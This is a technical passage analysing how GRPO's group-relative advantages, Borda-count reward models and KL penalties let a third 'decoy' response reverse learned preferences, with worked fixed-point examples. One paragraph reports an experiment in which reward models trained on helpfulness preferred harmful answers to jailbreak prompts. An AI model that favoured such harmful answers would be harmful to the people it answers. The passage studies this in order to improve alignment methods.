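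### A decoy among the groupmates

Disagreement between judges can reverse the order even without scaling. Suppose every judge is consistent, but 60% rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A. During training, each response's reward is its win rate against the others in its group, as decided by randomly drawn judges. Copies of the same response tie.

A beats B in 60% of comparisons, so A has the higher win rate when the group contains no C. The table shows the expected win rates as C becomes more common, with A and B sharing the remaining places equally.

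| Share of C among groupmates | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 23% |
| 20% | 56% | 56% | 26% |
| 40% | 57% | 67% | 32% |

B overtakes A once C exceeds 20% of groupmates. A's win rate doesn't fall, but B catches up because it beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The attraction effect has the same structure, with B as the target and C as the decoy. Every judge ranks C below B, but the judges are split on whether C is better than A. The decoy in the beer experiment may have changed what individual students wanted, but here no judge's preferences change, and the reversal comes entirely from averaging.

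Centring doesn't remove this effect. Each comparison produces one win in total, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, and centring subtracts one half from every response's win rate. The threshold is therefore 20% at any group size. Scaling doesn't change the threshold either if one judge ranks the whole group without ties, because the win rates are then the same evenly spaced numbers in every group. Pref-GRPO uses win rates to avoid magnifying small score differences, but this can make the reward depend on the comparison set in a new way. The decoy has the lowest win rate in every row, so training will tend to make it rarer.

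### A compromise, and a formula for the threshold

Judges don't all have to agree that the third response is worse than one of the others. Suppose L, M and R are ordered along one dimension, such as length, with L the shortest. From best to worst, 52% of judges rank them L, M, R, 38% rank them M, R, L, and the remaining 10% rank them R, M, L. R is some judges' favourite, and no judge ranks M last.

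L beats both M and R in 52% of comparisons, but M beats R in 90%. M's average win rate therefore exceeds L's once R makes up more than 5% of groupmates, which in a group of sixteen is less than one response on average. R helps M here much as an extreme alternative helps the middle option in the compromise effect.

One formula gives the threshold in the noise, decoy and compromise examples. Write p(i, j) for the chance that i beats j, and suppose i leads j head to head. Against groupmates of which a share s are a third response k, and the rest are i or j, i's win rate exceeds j's by

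$$\left(p(i,j)-\tfrac12\right)(1-s)-\left(p(j,k)-p(i,k)\right)s$$

The order reverses when s exceeds

$$s^*=\frac{p(i,j)-\frac12}{\left(p(i,j)-\frac12\right)+\left(p(j,k)-p(i,k)\right)}$$

| Leader and rival | Leader's head-to-head wins | Third response | Leader's wins against it | Rival's wins against it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60% | Z | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| A and B | 60% | C | 60% | 100% | 20% |
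| L and M | 52% | R | 52% | 90% | 5% |

A third response can easily reverse the order of two others when their head-to-head result is close and the loser does much better against the third response. The reversal happens because some judges rank the third response between the other two. The 40% of judges who prefer B to A rank C between them, so each C in a group gives B a win and A a loss. The 60% who prefer A rank C below both, so C gives neither an advantage over the other. The same reasoning applies to the noise example, where Z falls between Y's high score and X's score 40% of the time.

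The formula also shows when reversal is impossible. If i beats every third response at least as often as j does, then i stays ahead whatever the groupmates are. This holds whenever the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two fixed qualities, as in the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of noisy comparisons:

$$p(i,j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Here r is a response's quality. So noise can reverse an order based on win rates only if it differs between responses, as it did for X and Y. Otherwise, a reversal requires judges to disagree in a way that no single quality score can express.

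### The Borda count

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, has a name for a response's average win rate. In the *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each rival that a voter places below it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the version that applies to language models. If q is the distribution from which the compared responses come, then

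$$\text{Borda}(i)=\sum_j q(j)\,p(i,j)$$

The win rates in the decoy table are Borda scores. When each group has two responses and different responses never tie, GRPO's expected advantage is twice the Borda score minus one, where the Borda score is computed with the current policy as q.

The Borda count also appears in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when the judges differ in ways that are not included in the reward model's input, its scores rank responses by their Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward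 model that can give each response any score.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the real one:

$$\sum_j q(j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\text{Borda}(i)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits two well-known weaknesses of the Borda count, a voting rule. Both methods can reject a majority's first choice or an option that beats every other option head to head. In the decoy example, A is the first choice of 60% of judges and beats both B and C head to head, yet it ranks below B.

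Such a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours a response that few people dislike over one with a narrow majority and strong opposition. In the compromise example, M may be a better answer than L, which 48% of judges rank last. The usual criticism is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

We can't tell from rankings alone which answer is better, because they don't show how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant trained on feedback mostly from high-income students. These students slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Mentioning the grants has the higher average utility, but preference learning discourages it. Under mild conditions, the Borda order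 matches the order of average utility if the noise in each person's utility has the same distribution for every response. But they prove that, in general, no method that uses only comparison results can always recover the order of average utility.

The position of C offers a possible defence of the Borda count, because the 40% of judges who put C between B and A may prefer B more strongly than the judges who rank A and B next to each other prefer A. But this inference depends on how densely the sampled responses cover the range of quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score replaces each judge's utility for a response with its percentile among the alternatives. Sampling more responses between B and A therefore widens the gap in percentiles without changing the gap in utility. Even if B should win, how often the policy produces C is a poor reason for it.

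Their experiments support the theorem. In a small simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility. They also trained reward models on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. They tested these models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. This experiment varied the mix of judges and not the responses being compared, so it shows that hidden disagreement affects the reward but doesn't measure how the comparison set affects it.

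To expose such disagreement, the same paper trains models that predict a range of scores for each response. One of these models preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when responses were ranked by their average scores, and 13% when they were ranked by scores from the bottom of the range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If C makes up 40% of groupmates, the 60% of judges who favour A can put A back ahead of B by falsely ranking C above B. B then beats C only 40% of the time, so A scores higher than B whatever C's share.

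How developers record disagreement also affects whether this dependence persists. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the decoy example, the record would then show A always beating both B and C. The 40% minority would have no influence on the result, so no number of Cs could put B ahead of A.

### Reward models that remember their comparisons

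A finished reward model that reads one response at a time gives each response a fixed score, so the other responses in a group cannot reverse the average order of two responses. But that order may depend on an earlier comparison set, the responses people compared when developers built the reward model.

Suppose two developers use the same judges from the decoy example, but C makes up 10% of the compared responses in the first developer's data and 30% in the second's. By the Borda theorem, the first reward model scores A above B and the second scores B above A. If both developers then run GRPO, each run will keep its own reward model's order, so changing the other responses in a group will not reveal the reversal.

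Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses people compared. The theorem guarantees only that some gap between two scores will change, but the decoy example shows that the change can reverse their order. This dependence also means that a reward model can go out of date. As training changes the policy, new comparisons involve different responses, and a reward model fitted to them may rank the old responses differently.

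Near-copies make the problem worse because ten versions of C have the same effect on the order of A and B as one version sampled ten times as often. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings of one answer in a dataset may reflect how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people prefer. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but deciding when two paraphrases count as the same answer is harder.

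Munos and colleagues propose learning a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its prediction for A against B is 60% regardless of how often C appeared. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on. Even if the model's predictions don't depend on the comparison set, training with them may still do so. If GRPO averages the predictions over a group, the result is again a Borda score. The comparison set is then the current policy's responses, which change during training, instead of a fixed dataset.

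### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility these methods can lose. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry noise. A *sharpness* κ sets how reliably people pick the response they prefer. At a sharpness of 10, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the one they prefer 73% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations.

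When nothing ties the policy to a reference policy, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most

$$\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}\right)^2$$

which is about 25 at a sharpness of 10. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduce this bound to

$$\kappa\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

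or about 10, whatever the number of responses. That is close to the best possible bound for the Borda count when the sharpness is high. The method that Munos and colleagues propose, *Nash learning*, does better. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, and its distortion is half of Alipour and Goyal's bound. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less.

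The gap widens when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with the sharpness. The proof uses a third response that reverses the order of two others. With a sharpness of 10, the construction works with these numbers:

| Response | Utility for most people | Utility for 1 person in 5,000 | Average utility |
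|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

D is 500 times as good as E on average and beats it in 73% of comparisons. Both nearly always lose to F, but E loses slightly less often, because the rare people who love E choose it almost every time. If nearly all the comparisons involve F, the reward model scores E above D. This does harm when the reference policy almost never produces F and the trained policy must stay close to the reference, because training then can't shift the policy to F and instead favors E over D.

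This is an extreme worst case. By the threshold formula, F has to make up more than 99.99% of the compared responses. The result also requires F to be almost absent from the reference policy. That combination could happen if developers reuse a reward model built from another model's responses. It is less likely in GRPO with a pairwise judge, where the groupmates come from the policy itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

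### When preferences run in a circle

Majority preferences have a clear order in the decoy and compromise examples, but they can also form a cycle, even when each judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example equivalent to three judges who rank responses 1, 2 and 3 in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. The threshold formula still applies, and response 1 has a higher win rate than response 2 only when response 3 makes up less than a third of groupmates.

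A single score per response cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL) therefore uses a judge that scores pairs of responses along several learned dimensions, intended to capture different aspects of quality. On each dimension, GPRL averages a response's scores against the rest of its group, then centres and scales these averages. The response's advantage is a weighted sum of the results across dimensions.

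If the judge has one dimension, it places each response on a circle, and the score of one response against another is the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle behave like rock, paper and scissors. In a group with two rocks, one paper and one scissors, GPRL gives paper an advantage of +1.41, scissors −1.41 and each rock zero. Replacing one rock with a second paper reverses the order of paper and scissors, giving each paper zero and scissors +1.41.

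GPRL's judge can represent a cycle, but the advantage is computed by averaging over the current group, which turns the cycle into a single ranking that depends on that group. The paper describes the one-dimensional version as equivalent to ordinary GRPO with a single reward. The calculation is the same, but the reward in GPRL is an average over the group.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using groups of eight, GPRL had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to general requests. GRPO with a conventional reward model reached 41.9%, and GPRL with one dimension instead of three reached 44.2%. One dimension is enough to represent a cycle, so most of the improvement over GRPO probably came from something other than handling cycles. Scaling each dimension separately accounts for some of the improvement. With one scale for all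 the dimensions, the win rate fell to 52.3% and the answers became about 30% longer.

Scaling each dimension separately can also reverse the order, even without noise or disagreement between judges. Suppose response P is ahead of Q by 0.1 on one dimension, Q is ahead of P by 0.1 on the other, and the two dimensions have equal weight. Add a response that is 0.3 below Q on the first dimension and midway between P and Q on the second. It widens the spread of the first dimension, so P's lead there shrinks to 0.59 standard deviations, while Q's lead on the second is 2.45. Q now has the higher advantage. The added response is worse than Q on both dimensions but better than P on one, like the decoys Huber and colleagues gave their students. A mirror-image decoy, far behind on the second dimension, would put P ahead.

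## Working out which preferences remain when training settles

In the decoy example, B leads A only while C makes up more than 20% of the groupmates. Those groupmates are sampled from the policy, so whether the reversal lasts depends on C's share at the fixed point.

### The fixed-point equation

Vojnovic and Yun derive the fixed point for one prompt at a time. They start from a response's *expected group-relative preference*, which is its expected advantage when the policy supplies all its groupmates. Write A(o) for this number, π(o) for the probability that the policy gives response o, and π_ref(o) for the probability under the reference policy. GRPO tries to raise the average of A(o) over the policy's responses, minus beta times a penalty. For each sampled response, the penalty is

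$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}-1$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, this formula equals the *direct KL divergence*, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over those responses. But training follows the slope of the penalty, and the program computes that slope while holding the sampled responses fixed. It ignores the fact that a different policy would have sampled different responses. Vojnovic and Yun show that the slope with respect to π(o) is then

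$$1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}$$

The *reverse KL divergence* is the average of ln(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, and its slope is −π_ref/π. The slope of GRPO's penalty has an extra 1, which has no effect because it is the same for every response and the probabilities must add up to one. GRPO's penalty therefore acts as a reverse KL divergence, although *DeepSeekMath* presents it as an estimate of the direct KL divergence.

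Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the same result and call the penalty's effect incidental, because the term that holds the policy near the reference, π_ref/π − 1, is in the formula only to reduce noise. Without that term, the gradient would average zero and there would be no penalty in practice. In their simulations, policies trained with the original formula settled at the optimum for the reverse divergence instead of the intended one.

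At the fixed point, the reward and the penalty balance for every response that the policy still produces:

$$\pi(o)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-A(o)/\beta}$$

Vojnovic and Yun's version also subtracts the policy's average A, but this is zero because the advantages in every group sum to zero. The equation is harder to solve than it looks because A(o) depends on π, but it implies that every response with nonzero probability has an expected advantage below beta. With a beta of 0.04, a response with an expected advantage of −1 keeps one twenty-sixth of its reference probability.

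Multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one turns the penalty into the direct KL divergence. The fixed point then has an exponential form, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{A(o)/\beta}$$

### Groups of two and very large groups

With only two possible responses, Vojnovic and Yun can solve the equation exactly. In groups of two, let γ be the better response's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. Under the original penalty, its probability at the fixed point is

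$$\pi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

The better response's final probability is at least 1 − β/γ, however unlikely the reference policy made that response. In very large groups, only the order of the two mean rewards matters, and the minimum is 1/(1 + β²). The table shows the final probability for β = 0.04.

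| Group size and result | Reference probability 50% | Reference probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Two, wins 60% of comparisons | 91.0% | 80.2% |
| Two, always wins | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Very large, higher mean reward | 99.96% | 99.84% |

A response that 60% of judges prefer ends up as 91% of the output, even though the policy began with an even split. The penalty prevents the minority's answer from disappearing, but that answer's share of the output is far below its share of support.

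Very large groups produce the most extreme result because scaling weakens the penalty as training succeeds and the policy concentrates on one answer. If r is the response's mean reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's rewards, then A(o)/β in the fixed-point equation becomes (r − m)/(βσ). Scaling therefore has the same effect as using unscaled rewards with a penalty weight of βσ. On a pass/fail prompt with a 50% pass rate, σ is 0.5, so a β of 0.04 works like 0.02. At a 99% pass rate, σ is about 0.1, so the same β works like 0.004.

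### Checking the odds against Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom requires the odds between two responses to stay the same when a third becomes available. Suppose one reference policy produces two responses, with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, equally often. Another also produces a third response with a reward of 0, and each of the three has a probability of one third. The table gives the odds of the first response against the second at the fixed point for each reference policy, with a beta of 1 and very large groups.

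| Advantage | Penalty | Odds without the third response | Odds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | Direct KL | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Centring only | Original | 2.41 | 2.73 |
| Centring and scaling | Original | 5.83 | 6.34 |
| Centring and scaling | Direct KL | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Only centring with the direct KL penalty satisfies the axiom in general. The policy's average reward cancels out of the exponential formula, leaving a softmax in which the odds between two responses depend on their rewards, beta and their reference probabilities. In groups of eight, the factor of (G − 1)/G reduces the odds to 2.40, but adding a third response still doesn't change them.

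With the original penalty, the average reward doesn't cancel. Centring alone gives

$$\pi(o)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\beta+m-r(o)}$$

which is the formula that Tang and Munos also obtain. Adding a response with a reward of 0 lowers the average reward m from 0.71 to 0.58. The odds are (1 + m)/m, so they rise from 2.41 to 2.73. A third response with a reward of 1 would have raised the average and reduced the odds to 2.22.

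Adding a very bad third response can also violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises an existing option's probability. If the third response has a reward of −10, the first response's probability rises from 71% to 74%. The policy still produces the bad response about 3% of the time, which lowers the average reward and so raises the first response's reward relative to that average. This resembles a decoy effect, and it occurs even with a perfectly consistent scorer and no division by the standard deviation.

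Scaling also makes the learned preferences depend on which responses are available, because adding a third response changes the policy's reward spread and therefore the effective penalty. When beta is 1, the direct KL penalty is too weak to stop the first response from taking all the probability. When beta is 2, the odds are 3.25 without the third response and 2.75 with it.

The same combination can also have more than one outcome. Vojnovic and Yun find that two responses can have two sets of balancing probabilities when beta is large. With a beta of 2 and an even reference, the better response has a probability of about 76% in one set and about 98.6% in the other. The second set is unstable, so a policy that starts below 98.6% settles at 76%, and one that starts above it moves towards certainty.

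If rewards are fixed and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the one with the higher reward still ends up more probable under all four combinations. A higher reward means a higher expected advantage, which both fixed-point formulas turn into a higher probability. The failures of Luce's axiom in the table therefore change the strength of a preference but not its direction.

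### Following the decoy through training

Fixed rewards are essential to that result. In the decoy example the reward is a win rate, which changes with the policy, so even a softmax formula can reverse the order. Let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities for A, B and C. In groups of two, A's expected advantage exceeds B's by 0.2 − c, and B's exceeds C's by b + c. With the direct KL penalty and a reference policy that produces all three equally often, the fixed point satisfies

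$$\ln\frac{a}{b}=\frac{0.2-c}{\beta},\qquad \ln\frac{b}{c}=\frac{b+c}{\beta}$$

A and B tie when c is 0.2, which makes a and b both 0.4. The second equation then gives ln 2 = 0.6/β, so β is about 0.87. B stays ahead of A only if β is above this threshold. With the original penalty, the threshold is 0.72.

Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default penalty weight in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. At that value, the policy ends up producing A 98.7% of the time, B 0.8% and C 0.5% under the direct KL penalty, and 87.6%, 7.9% and 4.5% under the original penalty. A is far ahead in both cases. C always loses to B and usually loses to A, so training makes C rare, and B no longer gets the easy wins over C that had put it ahead.

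A penalty strong enough to preserve the reversal also keeps the policy so close to the reference that the reversal hardly matters. With a uniform reference and the direct KL penalty, B's probability is at most about 4% larger than A's at any beta.

The reversal in the compromise example is harder to prevent, because a 5% share for R is enough to produce it. Under the same assumptions, M stays ahead if beta exceeds about 0.19. At a beta of 0.04, L leads M by 73% to 27% and R has almost disappeared.

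### When a third response still matters

A reference policy that strongly favours C lowers the threshold for beta. If it produces C 60% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, B stays ahead when beta exceeds 0.33. Even if it produces C 99% of the time, beta has to exceed 0.10. A beta of 0.04 would be too weak to preserve the reversal, although training would take longer to undo it.

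That delay makes early stopping a more realistic concern. A policy might start with the same 60% share of C and train without a penalty in groups of two, with each small update multiplying a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected advantage. B gains much faster than A at first, and its lead peaks at about 50% to 30%, when C has fallen to 20%. A then starts to catch up, but takes more than twice as long to draw level as B took to reach its largest lead. A developer who stopped at the peak would have a model that prefers B, although further training would eventually make it prefer A.

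The reversal can last indefinitely if C keeps entering the comparisons from outside the policy. Suppose a developer compares each response with a stored example of C 30% of the time and with another response from the policy the rest of the time. C's share of the comparisons then always stays above the 20% threshold. With a beta of 0.04, a uniform reference and the direct KL penalty, the policy settles at producing B about 92% of the time. Weakening the penalty increases B's lead, because only the penalty now keeps the policy from moving further toward B.

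Groupmates sampled from an older version of the policy are a milder case. They include more Cs than the current policy would produce, but that number also falls as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes that reweighting old samples fully removes the error only when the advantage doesn't depend on the policy that produced them. A group mean or standard deviation depends on that policy, so reweighting may not restore the comparison set that the current policy would have produced.

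A third response also won't fade if it wins. In the noisy-score example, Z usually wins, so training makes it more common. With groups of two, the direct KL penalty and a beta of 0.04, X would be about 148 times as likely as Y if the model couldn't produce Z, but with Z available, Y is hundreds of millions of times as likely as X. This has little practical effect on that prompt because Z makes up more than 99% of the output. Y also has a higher mean score than X, so the reversal here corrects their order.

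If preferences run in a circle, no response beats all the others and the comparison set stays mixed. For the three judges with rotated rankings, the direct KL penalty and a uniform reference leave each response with a probability of one third. Without the penalty, the probabilities tend to cycle because each response gains when the one it beats is common, so the most likely response depends on when training stops.

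### What the analysis leaves out

Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can gain by changing a probability. This is reasonable at a fixed point, where the old and new policies are the same. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) adds that clipping stays inactive throughout training if the steps are small enough. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tested larger steps in simulation, reusing each batch up to eight times with clipping. The final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.074, summed over all responses. Clipping can still change how long training takes, which matters when a reversal is temporary.

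The analysis also assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response separately, which a neural network can't do because all its responses come from the same parameters. The strongest evidence that fixed points can still predict real training comes from an experiment in the same paper that trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer prompts with one of four letters. All 12 runs with an exact prediction ended within 0.018 of it by the same measure. The runs used rewards that depend on the group and no KL penalty, so they support the general approach but don't test Vojnovic and Yun's penalty formulas. The probabilities of four letters are also much easier to adjust separately than those of four kinds of essay.

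Treating each prompt alone also leaves out how training on one prompt changes the answers to others. That effect could make C fade faster, or keep C common if it is a good answer to other prompts.

The fixed point depends on expected advantages, but training uses only the responses it samples. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that a correct response outside the sampled group gets no direct reinforcement from the reward. If A is so rare that it is never sampled, the policy can end up always producing B, even though 60% of judges prefer A. Without a penalty, that policy is also a fixed point, because copies of B all have the same expected reward. The penalty could make A more common again, but only slowly if A is also rare under the reference policy.

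Finally, the equations treat a response as a single choice, but GRPO applies its penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the slopes of the token penalties do not add up to the slope of either KL divergence over whole responses. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that they differ because a penalty on whole responses also counts, for each token, how far the later tokens drift from the reference, while a token-level penalty counts only the drift at that token. The odds in the table are therefore exact for a model that makes one choice, such as picking a letter, but only a guide for one that writes paragraphs.

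### The penalties that current training uses

Many developers have dropped the penalty since Vojnovic and Yun wrote. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL now lists a default beta of zero and describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses no penalty but keeps the scaling, while *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) drops both.

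Other papers keep the penalty at various strengths. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) sets beta to 0.0001, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) still uses 0.04 with scaling. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that removing the penalty made a negligible difference to the model's average score, but kept it for the final run. All these values are well below the thresholds in the decoy and compromise examples.

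Developers who use a penalty usually use the original one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that popular implementations use this version, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the slope wrong. The important exception is *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO. It uses centring without scaling and multiplies the penalty by the ratio of new to old token probabilities, the same correction Vojnovic and Yun describe. This is the combination that satisfies Luce's axiom in the one-choice analysis.

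DeepSeek made the change to keep training stable. When the current policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does, the original penalty pushes the probability back up with a force that has no upper limit, which DeepSeek found made training noisy. It also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some areas, such as mathematics.

Replacing the reference policy during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, weakens the penalty further. If training reached the softmax fixed point before each replacement, each round would multiply the odds again, from 2.72 after the first round to 7.39 after the second and about 22,000 after the tenth. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further in its GRPO baseline by penalizing movement away from the policy that generated the current batch. That penalty disappears at a fixed point, where the two policies are the same, so it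 slows training without tying the result to the original model. The slowing was still useful, since GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse.

With a weak, moving or absent penalty, a decoy that keeps losing will eventually become rare if training continues and the policy samples the better alternatives. But these runs stop after a set number of steps or when a benchmark score levels off, and a good average score doesn't show whether A has overtaken B on any particular prompt.

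## Handling rewards that depend on the group by design

In the decoy and compromise examples, a response's reward depended on the other responses in its group as a side effect of how judges compared them. Some developers add such a dependence on purpose, because ordinary GRPO doesn't reward a model for varying its answers. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, every correct response in a pass/fail group receives the same advantage, regardless of how the policy divides its probability among the correct answers. For example, three copies of one proof are rewarded as much as three different proofs.

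Some rewards give a bonus to responses that differ from others in their group. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies a response's quality by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a reward based on how many stories in the group share a genre, style or tone. Other rewards aim at *distributional alignment*, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) presents as a way to respect the variety of human opinion. Under this goal, a model should give each answer to a contested survey question about as often as people do, instead of always giving the most popular one.

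All these rewards are meant to fall when a response resembles others in its group. Developers usually pass them to GRPO without changing how it calculates advantages. The short-story method and *Creative Priming* (2026), which tests diversity rewards, both use the standard centring and scaling.

### Why the usual case for centring fails

Centring is harmless for ordinary rewards because a baseline cancels out of the average update. Write b for the baseline and ∇ log π(y) for the change in the model's parameters that makes response y more likely. Averaged over the policy's responses, the baseline contributes

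$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the last sum is constant and its slope is zero. This argument treats b as the same number whichever response the policy produces. *Le Critique* gives a sufficient condition, that the information used to compute the baseline is independent of the choice being scored. When each response has its own fixed score, the scores of the other responses in the group meet this condition, and including the response's own score in the mean only shrinks the update by a constant factor.

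A diversity bonus breaks the condition. A response that differs from the rest of its group receives a bonus, but it also raises its groupmates' bonuses, because each of them now has a groupmate unlike itself. This raises the group mean, so centring cancels part of the response's own bonus.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reward answers that are uncommon in the group. They argue that any such reward is compatible with GRPO if it is finite and neither its formula nor any randomness in it involves the policy's parameters. Those conditions would be enough if training credited every response with the whole group's reward, but they aren't enough with a group-mean baseline, because the baseline can depend on the response being scored even when the policy's parameters don't appear in the reward's formula.

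### A response's effect on its groupmates

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what training with such a baseline pursues instead. They assume that a reward doesn't depend on the order of the groupmates, and they leave out scaling at first. For a response y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. Economists call this kind of effect on others an *externality*. The average update then strengthens each response in proportion to

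$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$$

where α depends on the training method. To raise the group's average reward, training has to count everything a response does for the group, so α must be 1. A method whose baseline comes from outside the group ignores the effect on groupmates, so α is 0. For GRPO,

$$\alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}$$

The proof follows from centring, which, apart from a constant factor, gives a response its own reward minus the average reward of its G − 1 groupmates. Given the response, the expected difference is own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1). With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it does not affect how responses compare. When the reward depends on the group, ext(y) can vary, and GRPO penalizes a response for raising its groupmates' rewards.

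Gao and colleagues interpret this as a zero-sum tournament, in which each response's payoff is its lead over the average groupmate. Payoffs also add up to zero when scores are fixed, but then a response can get ahead only by scoring well. When rewards depend on the group, it can also get ahead by lowering the others' rewards. They compare this to natural selection in small populations, which can favour spite because an animal gains relative to its rivals by harming them. The effect is weaker in larger groups. α rises from −1 in a group of two to −1/15 in a group of sixteen, but it only approaches 0 and never reaches 1.

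### How much of a diversity bonus remains

Suppose a response's reward is its quality plus a bonus equal to its average distance from its groupmates, where distance is the same in both directions. Let D(y) be the expected distance between y and another response from the policy. The bonus adds D(y) to own(y). Response y also counts toward the bonus of each of its G − 1 groupmates, adding D(y)/(G − 1) to each, which adds a total of D(y) to ext(y).

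Training that maximizes the group's reward would therefore count the distance twice, once for the response and once for its groupmates. GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(G − 1) times. The share of the intended weight that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

This is 0 in a group of two, 1/3 in a group of four and 3/7 in a group of eight, and it stays below 1/2 for any group size. If the program instead scores the group as a whole and gives every response that score, centring subtracts the score from itself and leaves zero.

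The problem is clearest in groups of two. Suppose two responses each have quality 0.8, and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance). Each response earns 2.4 if the two are completely different (distance 1) and 0.8 if they are copies (distance 0). The rewards within each pair are equal, so all the advantages are zero, and training treats two different good answers the same as one good answer given twice.

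The outcome is worse when one response is slightly better than the other. If their qualities are 0.8 and 0.6, they get advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 when they are near-copies, and +0.3 and −0.3 when they are completely different. The bonus multiplies the difference in quality, so GRPO penalizes the weaker response three times as strongly when it is completely different from the better one. A larger bonus would increase this penalty.

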